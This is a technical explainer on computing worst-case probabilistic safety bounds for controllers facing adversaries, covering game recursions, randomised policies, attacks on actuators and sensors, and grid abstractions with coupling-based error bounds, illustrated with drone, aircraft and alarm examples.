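| holds back for two steps, then always pushes | 0.1098 |
| tosses a fair coin at every step | 0.1205 |
| always pushes | 0.1548 |

The second half of the proof works only if the adversary can choose a new reply at every step. If it must keep one rule for the whole run, a controller can learn that rule and exploit it. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs such a case with rewards. One of two actions earns 1 and the other −1, so a controller that tries one at random learns which to take from then on. The recursion doesn't account for this advantage because it lets the adversary swap the two rewards at every step. For a safety rule, the recursion would still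 give a valid upper bound, but a pessimistic one.

### What the number guarantees

In the alarm example, the probability of two alarms in a row within four steps is guaranteed to be at most 0.1548 for every adversary that can only push or hold back, provided that the table of probabilities is correct, the system starts in N and the controller follows the computed policy.

The bound depends on the start state and the horizon. From A it is 0.3756, and if there are several possible start states, the designer has to quote the largest value among them. Extending the horizon by one step raises the value at N to 0.199. The bound also applies only to a single mission. In ten separate runs from N, the probability of at least one violation can reach 81 per cent.

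The bound also applies to the run as seen from its beginning. The risk over the remaining three steps is 0.342 if the first step leads to A, more than twice the original figure, and 0.108 if it leads to N. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the two average to 0.1548. An operator who sees an alarm should therefore use the value for the current state, which the recursion has already computed.

The calculation does not check whether the model is accurate. Suppose a push during cautious operation in N actually leads to an alarm with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. The same controller then has a worst-case risk of 0.216, but the computed bound is still 0.1548.

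Because the recursion computes V_H for every state at once, it yields a map of safe and unsafe starting points. Ding and colleagues draw such a map for two aircraft on a possible collision course. Each can fly straight, turn left or turn right, and wind disturbs both. The controller steers one aircraft, and the adversary steers the other, whose intentions are unknown. A violation occurs if the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other during the next 2.5 minutes, which the model divides into ten steps. Outside a region of relative positions and headings, the worst-case probability of violation is below 1 per cent. They suggest that a warning system could start an evasive manoeuvre when this probability exceeds a threshold. Under the computed policy, the controlled aircraft flies straight while the other is far away and turns as it approaches the boundary of that region.

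### Time and memory

According to Zhong and colleagues, the running time is proportional to the horizon and to the numbers of product states, controller actions and adversary actions. The alarm example requires computing 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 expected values, leaving out F. Each expected value is a sum over next states, so if every state can lead to every other, the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of system states.

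In a larger case from the same study, a drone has to stay within 0.7 metres of the vehicle for a minute, divided into steps of 0.05 seconds. The finite version of the game has 3,501 system states, 2 automaton states, 13 permitted controller actions, 12 adversary actions and a horizon of 1,200 steps. The computation requires about 655 million expected values, or up to 2.3 trillion multiplications. The steps have to be computed in order, but many processors can share the work within each step because the values of different states do not depend on each other.

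The running time depends on the value of the horizon, so a horizon of a million requires a million rounds of computation even though it takes only seven digits to write down. Complexity theorists take this into account. For instance, *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) assumes that the horizon is given in binary.

Memory is usually the tighter limit. The cost-to-go function takes little space, because computing V_(n+1) requires only V_n, but the policy needs one stored action for each product state and step. For the drone that is 3,501 × 2 × 1,200, or about 8.4 million entries, which take 0.031 GB at four bytes each.

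The transition table is much larger because it holds one probability for every combination of present state, next state, controller action and adversary action, which makes 3,501 × 3,501 × 13 × 12, or 1.9 billion entries. Zhong and colleagues report 7.13 GB for it, more than 200 times the size of the policy table. It does not grow with the horizon or the automaton, since the same probabilities apply at every step and τ determines the automaton state. The policy table would reach the same size only at a horizon of about 270,000 steps, nearly four hours of flight.

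Each additional state dimension multiplies the number of grid points. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, three continuous state variables with 100 grid points each give a million states. With 125,000 controller actions and 10 adversary actions, the transition table would take 4.65 billion GB. They avoid building this table by replacing the system with a one-dimensional model, whose table takes 19 MB, and accounting for the error. When Ding and colleagues wrote, grid methods were typically limited to four continuous dimensions. Their aircraft model has three, on a grid of 715,473 points, and its complete transition table would take about 18,000 GB.

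Many finite models need far less memory, because each state leads to only a few others and the table can omit the zeros. PRISM-games, a program that checks properties of stochastic games, first constructs the whole game and then stores it this way, in sparse matrices, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022). Normally distributed noise removes this advantage, at least in principle, because it gives every next state a positive probability. A program can also save memory by recalculating the probabilities whenever it needs them, but this takes more time.

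Some systems, such as the spreading hazard that Lu and Kamgarpour study, have too many states for any computer to run the full recursion. Lu and Kamgarpour instead estimate by simulation how the hazard spreads from its initial extent, then run a smaller recursion over the robot's position and the automaton state. This approximates the true value, but the robot's policy can no longer respond to where the hazard has actually spread.

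Using a finished policy costs almost nothing. The drone controller in the 2021 study took about 0.07 milliseconds per step on average.

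## What the adversary may see and do

The backward computation lets the adversary see the controller's action before choosing its own, and this assumption can greatly change the result. In one single-step game, the controller and the adversary each pick left or right, and harm occurs if their choices match. An adversary that sees the controller's choice copies it, so the probability of harm is 1. If both have to choose at the same moment, the controller can toss a fair coin, and the probability of harm is then 1/2 whichever side the adversary picks. No policy does better, because a controller that goes left with probability p runs a risk of p if the adversary picks left and 1 − p if it picks right, and the larger of these is at least 1/2.

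### When the adversary moves second

In the leader-follower (Stackelberg) game that the recursion solves, a coin is useless to the leader because the follower waits until it has landed. If the controller picks each action u with probability ρ(u), the probability of a violation is an average of worst cases,

Σ over u of ρ(u) · max over w of E_n(s, u, w),

which, as the proof for the recursion showed, is never below the smallest of them, so deterministic policies are enough. If the players move simultaneously, the adversary has to settle on one w against the whole mix, and the probability becomes the worst case of an average,

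max over w of Σ over u of ρ(u) · E_n(s, u, w).

A bound computed for a follower also holds for an adversary that moves at the same time, because the worst case of an average never exceeds the average of the worst cases. Zhong and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the adversary does not choose rationally.

The drawback is that the bound may be loose, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. How loose it is depends on the game. In the left-right game, the bound is twice the value for simultaneous moves. In the alarm example it is exact, because an adversary that always pushes, without looking at the controller's action, reaches the bound of 0.1548.

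The order of moves also makes no difference if the controller is deterministic and the adversary knows its policy, because the adversary can then work out the next action from the current state and time, before the controller takes it. This applies to any deterministic neural network that an attacker has a copy of.

### When both move at once

If the controller and the adversary move simultaneously, each state and step defines a matrix game. Its rows are the controller's actions, its columns are the adversary's actions, and its entries are the expected values E_n(s, u, w).

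To see a case where randomising helps, change one number in the alarm example. If the controller acts briskly in A and the adversary holds back, let the next state be A with probability 0.4 instead of 0.3. With one step left in A, the probabilities of a violation are then:

| Controller's action | Adversary pushes | Adversary holds back |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| brisk | 0.3 | 0.4 |

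Against an adversary that sees its action, the controller should act briskly and accept a risk of 0.4. If the moves are simultaneous, it should be cautious with probability 1/4 and brisk with probability 3/4. The risk is then 0.35 whether the adversary pushes or holds back. The adversary can also guarantee a risk of 0.35 by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to push or hold back, so neither side can do better.

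For larger matrices, a linear program finds the mix. It minimises a number v subject to

Σ over u of ρ(u) · E_n(s, u, w) ≤ v for every w,

where the probabilities ρ(u) are not negative and add up to 1. The smallest possible v is V_(n+1)(s). Each program is easy to solve, but there are many of them. The drone model with 3,501 system states and 1,200 steps would need about 4.2 million, each with 14 unknowns.

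By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the controller loses nothing if the adversary knows the probabilities ρ(u). Only the outcome of each draw has to stay secret. A controller that alternates between left and right uses each side half the time, but an adversary that has noticed the pattern matches it at every step. The same happens if the adversary can predict the controller's random number generator, or is fast enough to see the motors respond and still act within the same step. In each case, the risk in the left-right game goes back up to 1.

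Over several steps, the best mix can depend on the time left. Suppose a robot has to cross a gap while an attacker holds a jammer that works only once. At each step the robot waits or crosses, and the attacker jams or holds back. If the robot crosses, it fails if the attacker jams and succeeds otherwise. If the robot waits and the attacker jams, the robot also counts as successful, because the jammer is spent. If the robot waits and the attacker holds back, they face the same choice again.

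Let v be the robot's guaranteed probability of success with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, a robot that crosses with probability p succeeds with probability 1 − p if the attacker jams and p + (1 − p)v if it holds back. The guarantee is highest when the two are equal, at p = (1 − v)/(2 − v). Starting from v = 0 with no steps left, the guaranteed probability is 1/2 with one step left, 2/3 with two and n/(n + 1) with n steps left. With ten steps left, the robot should cross with probability 1/11, and it succeeds with a probability of at least 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the attacker sees each decision before acting, it jams exactly when the robot crosses, and the guaranteed probability is 0.

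The robot needs randomness even though its move and the attacker's together determine the next state. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2008) notes that deterministic policies suffice for reachability and safety in games where the players take turns, but may not when they move simultaneously.

### When a best action exists

A player with finitely many actions always has a best one, but there may be no best action in a continuum. For example, if a controller may brake with any force strictly below a limit, and harder braking is always safer, then there is always a safer force than the one it chooses. The compactness condition on action sets rules this out, because a range of numbers is compact only if it is bounded and includes its endpoints. The condition that risk be continuous in the actions excludes a sudden jump at an endpoint, which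 could also leave a player without a best choice.

Each round of the recursion also integrates the function from the previous round, so that function must be measurable, which roughly means regular enough to have a well-defined integral. Taking a minimum and a maximum over infinitely many actions can destroy this property.

Kamgarpour and colleagues stated in 2011 that optimal policies exist under these two conditions in zero-sum reach-avoid games, in which the adversary tries to prevent exactly what the controller tries to achieve. They left out the proof for lack of space, and Ding and colleagues later published it. For a given state, the expected value is continuous in both actions. The adversary's action set is compact, so the adversary has a best reply to every action of the controller, and a selection theorem shows that these replies can form a measurable function. The value after the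 best reply is still continuous in the controller's action, so the same argument gives the controller a best action. The transition probabilities need not be continuous in the state, so the model can include a heater that switches on at exactly 18 degrees.

In the 2011 example, the drone has one second to reach its hover region above a ground vehicle. It can tilt by up to 10 degrees in steps of 2.5 degrees, so it can accelerate at up to about 1.7 m/s², while the vehicle can accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s². The computation gives the relative positions and speeds from which the drone succeeds along one axis with a probability of at least 80 per cent, however the vehicle drives.

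In the later collision example, both aircraft fly at 6 nautical miles per minute and can turn at 1 degree per second, so in one 15-second step each covers 1.5 nautical miles and turns by up to 15 degrees. The wind model takes into account that nearby aircraft meet similar gusts. When they are 5 nautical miles apart, the wind noise in their relative position has less than half the variance it has at 20 nautical miles.

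In this model, the other pilot knows at the start of each step which way the controlled aircraft will turn. A real pilot would need some time to notice, so the region in which the risk reaches 1 per cent is probably larger than necessary. Its boundary also comes from a calculation on a grid, and Ding and colleagues left to future work a proof that such calculations converge for games. If both sides chose their moves simultaneously, the model would be less pessimistic, but the controlled aircraft would generally need a randomised policy, meaning that it would sometimes choose at random which way to turn.

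For several aircraft, Ding and colleagues suggest computing the risk for each pair and dealing with the most dangerous pairs first. This helps set priorities but gives no guarantee for the whole group, because the best turn away from one aircraft may lead towards another.

### An attacker on the control channel

The adversary can also be an intruder who changes the commands on their way to the motors. *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Niu and Clark, 2019) models two such attacks. In a false data injection attack, the attacker adds a signal to the controller's command. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker multiplies the command by either 0 or 1.

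The attacker may study the controller's policy for as long as it likes, but both players act simultaneously at each step, so the controller randomises its actions. The assumption of simultaneous moves suits an attacker who injects a signal without seeing the current command. An intruder who can read each command before altering it moves second, and the controller's computed probabilities of success may then be too high.

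The controller tries to satisfy a temporal-logic formula over an infinite run. Niu and Clark translate the formula into a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition, like that of a Büchi automaton, depends on which states a run visits infinitely often. In the product game, they look for regions where the controller can stay forever and satisfy the formula whatever the attacker does. They then solve the problem of reaching one of these regions by value iteration, which starts with the value 1 inside the regions and 0 elsewhere and applies the matrix-game step until the values hardly change. The values never decrease, so stopping early underestimates the probability of success, which is a safe error when the goal is to complete a task.

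Their proof then takes the controller's policy from the limit of these values, which does not work in every game. In the jamming example, the values n/(n + 1) approach 1 while the probability of crossing approaches 0. A robot that follows the limiting policy waits forever, and an attacker who never jams defeats it. Chatterjee and colleagues report that in reachability games with simultaneous moves and no time limit, only policies that come arbitrarily close to the best value are guaranteed to exist. In the jamming game, a robot that crosses with a probability of 1 per cent at each step succeeds with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The problem does not arise with a finite horizon.

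In Niu and Clark's case study, a delivery drone on a map of 400 cells must visit three destinations in order, return home and stay there, all without hitting an obstacle. Its commands range from −0.3 to 0.3 along each axis, and the attacker can add between −0.2 and 0.2 to each command. Niu and Clark compare their controller with one designed as if there were no attacker. The table gives the probability of completing the mission from three of the eight starting cells they list.

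| Starting cell | Designed against the attacker | Designed without the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 13) | 0.898 | 0.615 |
| (7, 8) | 0.668 | 0.362 |
| (14, 8) | 0.489 | 0.170 |

The average gain over all eight cells is 29 percentage points. The product has 2,000 states, and computing the policy took 45 seconds on a laptop. Estimating the transition probabilities by simulation took 890 seconds. Niu and Clark do not include the error in these estimates in their results, so the probabilities in the table are not strict bounds.

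Sometimes the attacker can force a violation with certainty, so the probability of success is 0 for every controller. In these cases, Niu and Clark minimise the number of violations instead. A patrolling drone that ignores the attacker violates the obstacle rule about 2.0 times per round on average, and their controller reduces this to about 1.2.

### Actions outside the model and delays

A bound covers only the actions in the adversary's set W. When the drone is 0.48 metres ahead of the vehicle and drawing away at 0.2 m/s, the one-step risk is about 0.9 per cent if the vehicle can brake at no more than 0.6 m/s². If the vehicle can brake at 1.2 m/s², the risk is about 5.2 per cent.

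The direct remedy is to enlarge the set W, which raises the bound and lengthens the computation. There is also a limit to what a controller can withstand. The drone's motion depends only on u − w, so a vehicle that could accelerate as hard as the drone could cancel every correction.

If actions outside W are possible but rare, the designer can add their probability to the bound. For example, if they occur with a probability of at most 0.5 per cent over the whole horizon and the computed bound is 1 per cent, the total risk is at most 1.5 per cent. An adversary can also pick the transition probabilities within a given range, which is a common way to treat probabilities estimated from data.

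If commands take effect late, the state has to include the pending ones. In the drone model, which has 13 possible actions, a three-step delay multiplies the 3,501 states by 13³ = 2,197, giving about 7.7 million. The transition table does not grow, because the queue of commands advances in a fixed way, but the policy table grows from 0.031 GB to about 68 GB. A delay in the sensor readings is harder to handle, because the controller knows its own recent actions but not the adversary's, so it no longer knows the current state.

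An attacker may also falsify the controller's clock. *Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) studies this for rules with deadlines, using a game in which the adversary manipulates both the commands and the timing information. Niu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), gives an example with two water tanks whose levels must both reach 0.3, and lie within 0.1 of each other, before time 5. A controller designed without an adversary meets the deadline when there is no attack but misses it under attack, while one designed for the attack still meets it. The plotted runs illustrate the effect but do not show how often it occurs.

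### False readings and hidden states

Attacks on the sensors are the hardest to handle because the policy table needs the true pair (x, q). In the original alarm example, an attacker who also controls the sensor display can make it show A when the system is in N, and N when the system is in A. A controller that trusts these readings picks the wrong action every time, and its risk over four steps, starting from N, rises from 0.1548 to 0.432.

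It would do better to ignore the sensor. Without any readings, its best plan is to act cautiously for three steps and then briskly, which gives a risk of 0.2244.

The figure of 0.432 comes from the ordinary recursion, which applies because the controller and its response to readings are fixed. The adversary also chooses which reading to display, so its number of actions is multiplied by the number of possible readings. In general, the state must then include both the true automaton state and the one the controller has inferred from false labels. A trained attacker can also search for damaging readings, but it may miss the worst ones.

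Designing a good controller for such a sensor is much harder. Without an adversary, the controller can keep a belief (a probability for each possible state) and update it with every reading. When there is an adversary, the belief also depends on the adversary's past actions, which the controller does not know. For example, after one cautious step from N without a reading, the probability of being in A is 0.2 if the adversary pushed and 0.1 if it held back. The controller could instead store an action for every possible history of readings, but with two possible readings per step, there are more than a million histories after 20 steps.

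*Secure Control in Partially Observable Environments to Satisfy LTL Specifications* (2020) keeps the problem manageable by giving both players a fixed number of memory states. Its algorithm computes a controller of that size, and the designer can add memory states to improve the probability of success. Niu's thesis tests such controllers on a robot that has to reach a target on a grid without knowing its exact position. Over 100 runs, the robot reached the target in time more often when the controller had more memory and less often when the adversary did. The adversary never had more memory than the controller in these tests, whereas the bound for fully visible states also holds against an adversary that remembers the entire run.

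## Continuous systems, finite approximations and their error

The recursion needs a value for every pair (x, q). The automaton adds only a handful of states q, but the drone's position and velocity can be any real numbers, and no table can hold V_n for all of them. A formula could take the place of the table, and for a single step there is one. If m is the drone's expected next position, the noise carries it past half a metre with probability

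Φ((m − 0.5)/0.004) + Φ((−m − 0.5)/0.004),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution and 0.004 metres is the standard deviation of the noise. V_1 is the value of this expression for the drone's best action and the driver's worst reply. With two steps left, one has to average V_1 over all possible next positions and velocities, for every pair of actions and every starting point, and the result has no closed formula. V_3 then requires V_2 at every point. Haesaert and Soudjani consider approximation inevitable for continuous models in general, even without an adversary.

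### A finite game on a grid

The usual approximation is a finite abstraction, a game with finitely many states that stands in for the continuous one. Zhong and colleagues, in *Automata-Based Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Systems*, build it in four steps:

- They cut a bounded region of states into cells and pick a representative point x̂ in each cell.
- They do the same with the two ranges of actions, which gives finite sets of actions û and ŵ.
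- They set T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) to the probability that the continuous system, started exactly at x̂, lands in the cell of x̂′.
- They merge everything outside the region into one absorbing state.

Their drone has to stay within 0.7 metres of the vehicle, and the region covers these positions and relative speeds of up to 0.5 m/s. Cells of width 0.02 along both axes give 70 × 50 = 3,500 states, and the absorbing state makes the 3,501 mentioned earlier. For an upper bound on the probability of a violation, the absorbing state has to count as a violation even if only the speed has left the region, because the finite game no longer records the drone's position.

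The recursion runs on this game, but its result is not yet a bound for the real drone. Suppose the first drone has one step left, is moving away from the vehicle at 0.2 m/s, and is in a cell that spans 0.47 to 0.49 metres. V_1 is less than one in a million at the inner edge of the cell, 0.9 per cent at the centre and 55 per cent at the outer edge. A table that stores the central value for the whole cell therefore understates the risk at the outer edge by a factor of about 60.

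### Adding up the error of every step

The older remedy is to calculate an upper bound on the error and add it to the result. Suppose that moving the present state by a distance d changes the probability density of the next state by at most L · d at any point, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the transition probabilities. L is large when the noise is narrow, because a narrow bell curve has steep sides.

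Let η be the width of a cell and S the size of the region. Moving the starting point within its cell then changes the expected value of any function between 0 and 1 by at most L · S · η. The minimum over u and the maximum over w cannot enlarge this difference. Each step also inherits the error of the step before, so after H steps

|true probability − computed probability| ≤ H · L · S · η.

Zhong and colleagues applied a bound of this kind, which treats the axes separately, to their drone. The drone's noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in both position and velocity, so the slope of the bell curve reaches 605. Along the position axis, the error bound per step is 605 × 1.4 × 0.02, or about 16.9. The velocity axis adds about 12.1, and the effect of velocity on the next position adds about 0.9. The total is 29.9 per step and roughly 35,860 over 1,200 steps. This bound is uninformative because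 a probability always lies between 0 and 1.

The study also covers two shorter tasks and lists the finer grids that would make the error "reasonable":

| Rule for the drone | Steps | Error bound with cells of 0.02 | Finer cells (position, velocity), in millionths | Transition table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay within 0.7 m | 1,200 | 35,860 | 0.49, 0.64 | 2.2 × 10^19 GB |
| come within 0.5 m | 100 | 4,356 | 4.1, 5.2 | 2.2 × 10^16 GB |
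| come within 0.45 m and stay briefly | 40 | 1,345 | 12.9, 17.5 | 6.8 × 10^13 GB |

Even with the finer cells, the formula gives an error of 1.00 in all three cases, and the bound is informative only when the error is below 1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would require cells a hundred times narrower along both axes, which would make the transition table another hundred million times larger.

The bound is useful for short horizons, high-variance noise and few dimensions. About 3,900 cells keep the error below 1 per cent for a system with one state variable, a region of length 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a horizon of ten steps.

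Even a sharper estimate of the error at each step would not give a useful bound for the drone. Shifting its position by half a cell, 0.01 metres, moves the bell curve of its next position by half a standard deviation. This changes the probability of some sets of next positions by 0.197, so the errors add up to more than 1 after six steps. The bound is loose because it compares probabilities state by state. A drone a centimetre away from its representative point behaves almost the same, but it reaches any particular spot with a noticeably different probability.

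### Running both systems on the same noise

A better comparison is to run the real system and its abstraction side by side and measure how far apart they drift. This can be done with a coupling, a joint random experiment in which each system, taken alone, has the right probabilities. For example, suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. If the coins are tossed independently, the results differ about half the time. If one uniform random number between 0 and 1 decides both tosses, with heads for the first coin below 0.50 and for the second below 0.51, the results differ only 1 per cent of the time.

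An (ε, δ)-approximate probabilistic relation extends this idea to games. It singles out pairs (x, x̂) of a real and an abstract state that count as close, and it requires that

- the outputs of close states, such as the positions of the two drones, differ by at most ε;
- for every abstract action û there is a real action u such that, for every reply w of the adversary, there is an abstract reply ŵ after which the next states are again close with probability at least 1 − δ;
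- every real start state has a close abstract one.

In the second condition, the controller picks u before observing w, so the rule that translates û into u, called the interface function, may use x, x̂ and û but not w.

During operation, the controller stores the abstract state x̂, looks up û for the pair (x̂, q), and translates it into u. After the step, it updates x̂ using the new real state and the adversary's last action, which it must therefore determine with one step's delay. For the drone, this means measuring the vehicle's acceleration.

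The published matrices for the drone show where ε comes from. The interface function adds a correction to the planned action. For every centimetre that the real drone is ahead of the abstract one, it brakes by an extra 0.042 m/s², and for every centimetre per second that it is faster, by an extra 0.027 m/s². Both drones experience the same noise, which therefore cancels when one subtracts their states:

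difference(next) = (A + BK) · difference + rounding,

where the matrix A describes how the drone moves without control, B how its acceleration acts on it, and K the correction.

Zhong and colleagues measure the difference with a weighted distance that combines position and velocity and is never smaller than the gap in position. At each step, the correction shrinks this difference by 6.8 per cent, while rounding the state to the nearest representative point and the vehicle's acceleration to the nearest grid value adds at most 0.0197. The two effects balance at 0.0197/0.068, or about 0.29; the study gives ε = 0.2911. Once the difference is below this value, it stays there regardless of the noise and the driver's actions, so the coupling never fails and δ = 0.

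This guarantee reduces the acceleration available for planning. The drone can accelerate at up to 2.45 m/s², but the corrections may need up to 1.27 m/s² of this, so the plan for the abstract drone may use no more than 1.18 m/s².

If the abstraction has fewer state variables than the real system, the noise usually does not cancel completely in the difference between them. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so the designer has to choose a cut-off and count any larger noise value as a failure of the coupling. A lower cut-off gives a smaller ε and a larger δ.

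### The corrected recursion

The finite game now yields a bound if every step makes allowance for both errors. Off F, the recursion of Zhong and colleagues for safety rules is

V_(n+1)(x̂, q) = min over û of max over ŵ of [ (1 − δ) · Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) · V_n(x̂′, q̄(x̂′, q)) + δ ],

where the sum runs over all abstract states x̂′. As before, V_0 is 1 on F and 0 elsewhere, and the value on F stays 1. The sum differs from the earlier expected value only in q̄(x̂′, q), which replaces the automaton state that follows from the label of x̂′.

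The automaton should read the label of the real output, but the recursion has only the abstract output, which may differ from it by up to ε. To correct for this, the recursion takes every output within ε of the abstract output, finds the automaton states their labels lead to, and uses the state with the largest V_n, denoted q̄(x̂′, q).

The drone rule with the states "free", "close" and "recent" shows the effect. If ε is 0.05 metres and the abstract distance is 0.32 metres, the real distance is between 0.27 and 0.37 metres. From "free", the automaton moves to "close" if the real distance is at most 0.3 metres, and otherwise stays in "free". The recursion uses "close" because it has the stricter limits. At an abstract distance of 0.42 metres, the real distance is between 0.37 and 0.47 metres. From "free", all these distances lead back to "free", but from "close" the recursion must count a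 violation, even though a real distance of 0.38 metres would have been allowed.

For the rule "stay within 0.7 metres", the correction lowers the abstract drone's limit to 0.7 − 0.291 = 0.409 metres, so the approximation reduces the permitted distance by more than 40 per cent.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the two systems stay close and V_n bounds the remaining risk. If the coupling fails, nothing is known about the real state, so the recursion counts the failure as a violation. These two cases give the factor 1 − δ and the added δ in the recursion.

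The effect of δ over the whole horizon has a simple form. Subtracting both sides of the recursion from 1 shows that each step multiplies the probability of safety by 1 − δ. The factor is the same for all actions, so it does not change which action is best. If V_H⁰ is the result with δ = 0 and the same ε, then

V_H = 1 − (1 − δ)^H · (1 − V_H⁰).

In the alarm example, an abstraction with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01 would raise the four-step bound from 0.1548 to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8452, or about 0.188.

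The formula also implies that V_H is at least 1 − (1 − δ)^H from any state outside F, even if the abstract system never comes near a violation. With δ = 0.001, this minimum is about 2 per cent at 20 steps and about 70 per cent at 1,200 steps. A bound of 1 per cent over 1,200 steps requires δ to be below 8.4 in a million.

Such a small δ need not increase ε much, because normal distributions have thin tails. With a single noise variable, the cut-off has to rise from 3.3 standard deviations (for δ = 0.001) to about 4.5, which increases the noise's contribution to ε by roughly a third.

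One published figure conflicts with this floor. For a system with three state variables, δ = 0.001 and a horizon of 20 steps, Zhong and colleagues report that the rule holds with probability at least 99.90 per cent. Their recursion can give at most 0.999^20, or 98.02 per cent. The reported figure equals 1 − δ, the result for a single step, so it is not a reliable guarantee for all 20.

For tasks, where F means success, the corrections lower the computed probability instead of raising it. The controller maximises, the adversary minimises, and the recursion takes the automaton state with the smallest V_n among those compatible with ε. It keeps the factor 1 − δ but drops the added δ, because a failed coupling counts as no success. The factor applies only until the system reaches F, so for a task that takes ten steps it reduces the probability by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^10, even if the horizon is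 100.

### Why the result is an upper bound

The proof resembles the one for finite games. Let P_n(x, x̂, q) be the true probability of a violation within the remaining n steps when the controller follows the computed policy and the adversary follows an arbitrary strategy. The proof shows that V_n(x̂, q) ≥ P_n(x, x̂, q) for every close pair (x, x̂).

With no steps left, both sides are 1 on F and 0 elsewhere. Assume the claim for n steps and consider a close pair outside F with n + 1 steps left. It is easiest to follow the probability of safety, 1 − V. The real adversary plays some action w, and ŵ is its abstract counterpart. The recursion takes the worst ŵ, so this particular one can only be more favourable:

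1 − V_(n+1)(x̂, q) ≤ (1 − δ) · Σ T̂(x̂′ | x̂, û, ŵ) · (1 − V_n(x̂′, q̄(x̂′, q))).

For each x̂′, the factor 1 − δ is at most the probability that the real next state x′ is close to x̂′, so replacing the factor with that probability does not reduce the right-hand side. The right-hand side then covers only the outcomes in which the systems stay close. In each of these, the real output lies within ε of the abstract one, so the true automaton state q′ is among the candidates for q̄ and V_n(x̂′, q̄) ≥ V_n(x̂′, q′). By assumption, V_n(x̂′, q′) ≥ P_n(x′, x̂′, q′). The right-hand side is therefore at most the probability-weighted sum of 1 − P_n over the outcomes with close states. Adding the other outcomes cannot reduce this sum, and the total is 1 − P_(n+1)(x, x̂, q). The claim therefore holds for n + 1 steps.

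As in the finite game, an adversary with memory or coin tosses gains nothing.

The factor 1 − δ relies on an assumption that Zhong and colleagues state separately. The real next state must be close to x̂′ with probability at least 1 − δ for every x̂′, not just on average. Suppose the abstraction moves to a safe state or to F with probability 1/2 each, and δ = 0.1. The recursion gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. Without the assumption, all failures of the coupling could happen on moves to the safe state, and the real risk could reach 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. One would then have to add δ to the expected value without first multiplying that value by 1 − δ.

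Zhong and colleagues argue that the assumption adds no restriction in practice because existing methods for constructing such relations already enforce it. It holds automatically when δ = 0, as in the drone study, but should be checked when δ > 0, because a rare, very strong gust can both break the coupling and carry the abstraction to a state that only such gusts reach. Given that state, the probability that the coupling has failed may be far above δ.

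### The version without an adversary

The recursion for games builds on the work of Haesaert and Soudjani, whose systems have a controller and noise but no opponent. Their relation uses the same numbers ε and δ. Their operator also takes the least favourable automaton state compatible with ε, but it subtracts δ from the expected probability of success at every step and replaces negative results with 0.

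Multiplying by 1 − δ gives a higher guarantee. If E is the expected value, the loss is δ · E instead of δ, and E is at most 1. For a task that takes exactly 20 steps and otherwise always succeeds, with δ = 0.05, subtraction gives a guarantee of 0 and multiplication gives 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. Zhong and colleagues prove that their bound is never lower. Their operator also gives the higher guarantee in their example with three state variables, δ = 0.1 and 90 steps, where the output has to come within 0.3 of zero while staying between −2 and 2. The gain comes entirely from the extra assumption, since subtracting δ in full is correct wherever the failures happen.

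Haesaert and Soudjani also compute an upper bound on the probability that any controller can achieve. A designer who needs 95 per cent and finds a guarantee of only 90 can't tell from that alone whether the task is too hard or the approximation too coarse. If the upper bound is 93 per cent, no controller can meet the requirement, but if it is 99 per cent, a finer abstraction may help. They are mainly interested in tasks without a deadline, for which a fixed loss per step is a more serious problem.

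### What the drone study found

With ε = 0.2911 and δ = 0, the grid that was useless under the older bound gives informative guarantees. All three controllers use cells of width 0.02.

| Rule | Steps | Start (position, relative velocity) | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay within 0.7 m | 1,200 | 0.2 m, 0.2 m/s | 99.26% |
| come within 0.5 m without leaving 1 m | 100 | 0.6 m, 0.1 m/s | 94.77% |
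| come within 0.45 m and stay for three steps, without leaving 0.8 m | 40 | −0.48 m, 0.45 m/s | 98.75% |

Under the third rule, once the drone is within 0.1 metres, it needs to stay within 0.45 metres for only one more step. This shortcut does not improve the guarantee because ε is larger than 0.1, so the real drone might be outside the 0.1-metre range wherever the abstract drone is.

Zhong and colleagues simulated each controller 100,000 times, and every run succeeded. Here too the simulated vehicle accelerated at random, so the runs did not test the worst case. The true worst-case risk under the first rule could still be close to the bound of 0.74 per cent or far below it.

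The researchers also built controllers for the first two rules with the grid method of Kamgarpour, Ding and their colleagues, and these also succeeded in every simulated run. The newer method produced a usable guarantee, though not visibly better flying. The guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities are known, so it does not account for any error in estimating them from data.

### Systems with many dimensions

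The coupling makes coarse grids usable, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of state variables (the curse of dimensionality). With 100 cells per axis, the transition table has 10^8 entries per pair of actions for two variables and 10^24 for six.

One remedy is to simplify the system before laying the grid. Zhong and colleagues choose a matrix P and let a shorter vector x̂ represent the full state Px̂. In the example with the questionable figure of 99.90 per cent, a single number stands for three state variables, and the reduced system is

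x̂(next) = 0.55 x̂ + û + ŵ + 0.32 sin(0.80 x̂) + 0.83 · noise.

Its grid has only 101 states, which explains the drop in memory from 4.65 billion GB to 19 MB. The approximation error is ε = 0.1509, about 8 per cent of the half-width of the narrower permitted band, ±1.8. The doubt about the guaranteed probability does not affect the memory comparison.

The reduction works only if the full system can follow the reduced model. The points Px̂ lie on a line through the three-dimensional state space, and the controller must be able to cancel the system's own motion, which keeps pushing the state off that line. The adversary's push is harder to cancel because the controller acts before it knows w. Any part of that push that the reduced model does not reproduce contributes to ε.

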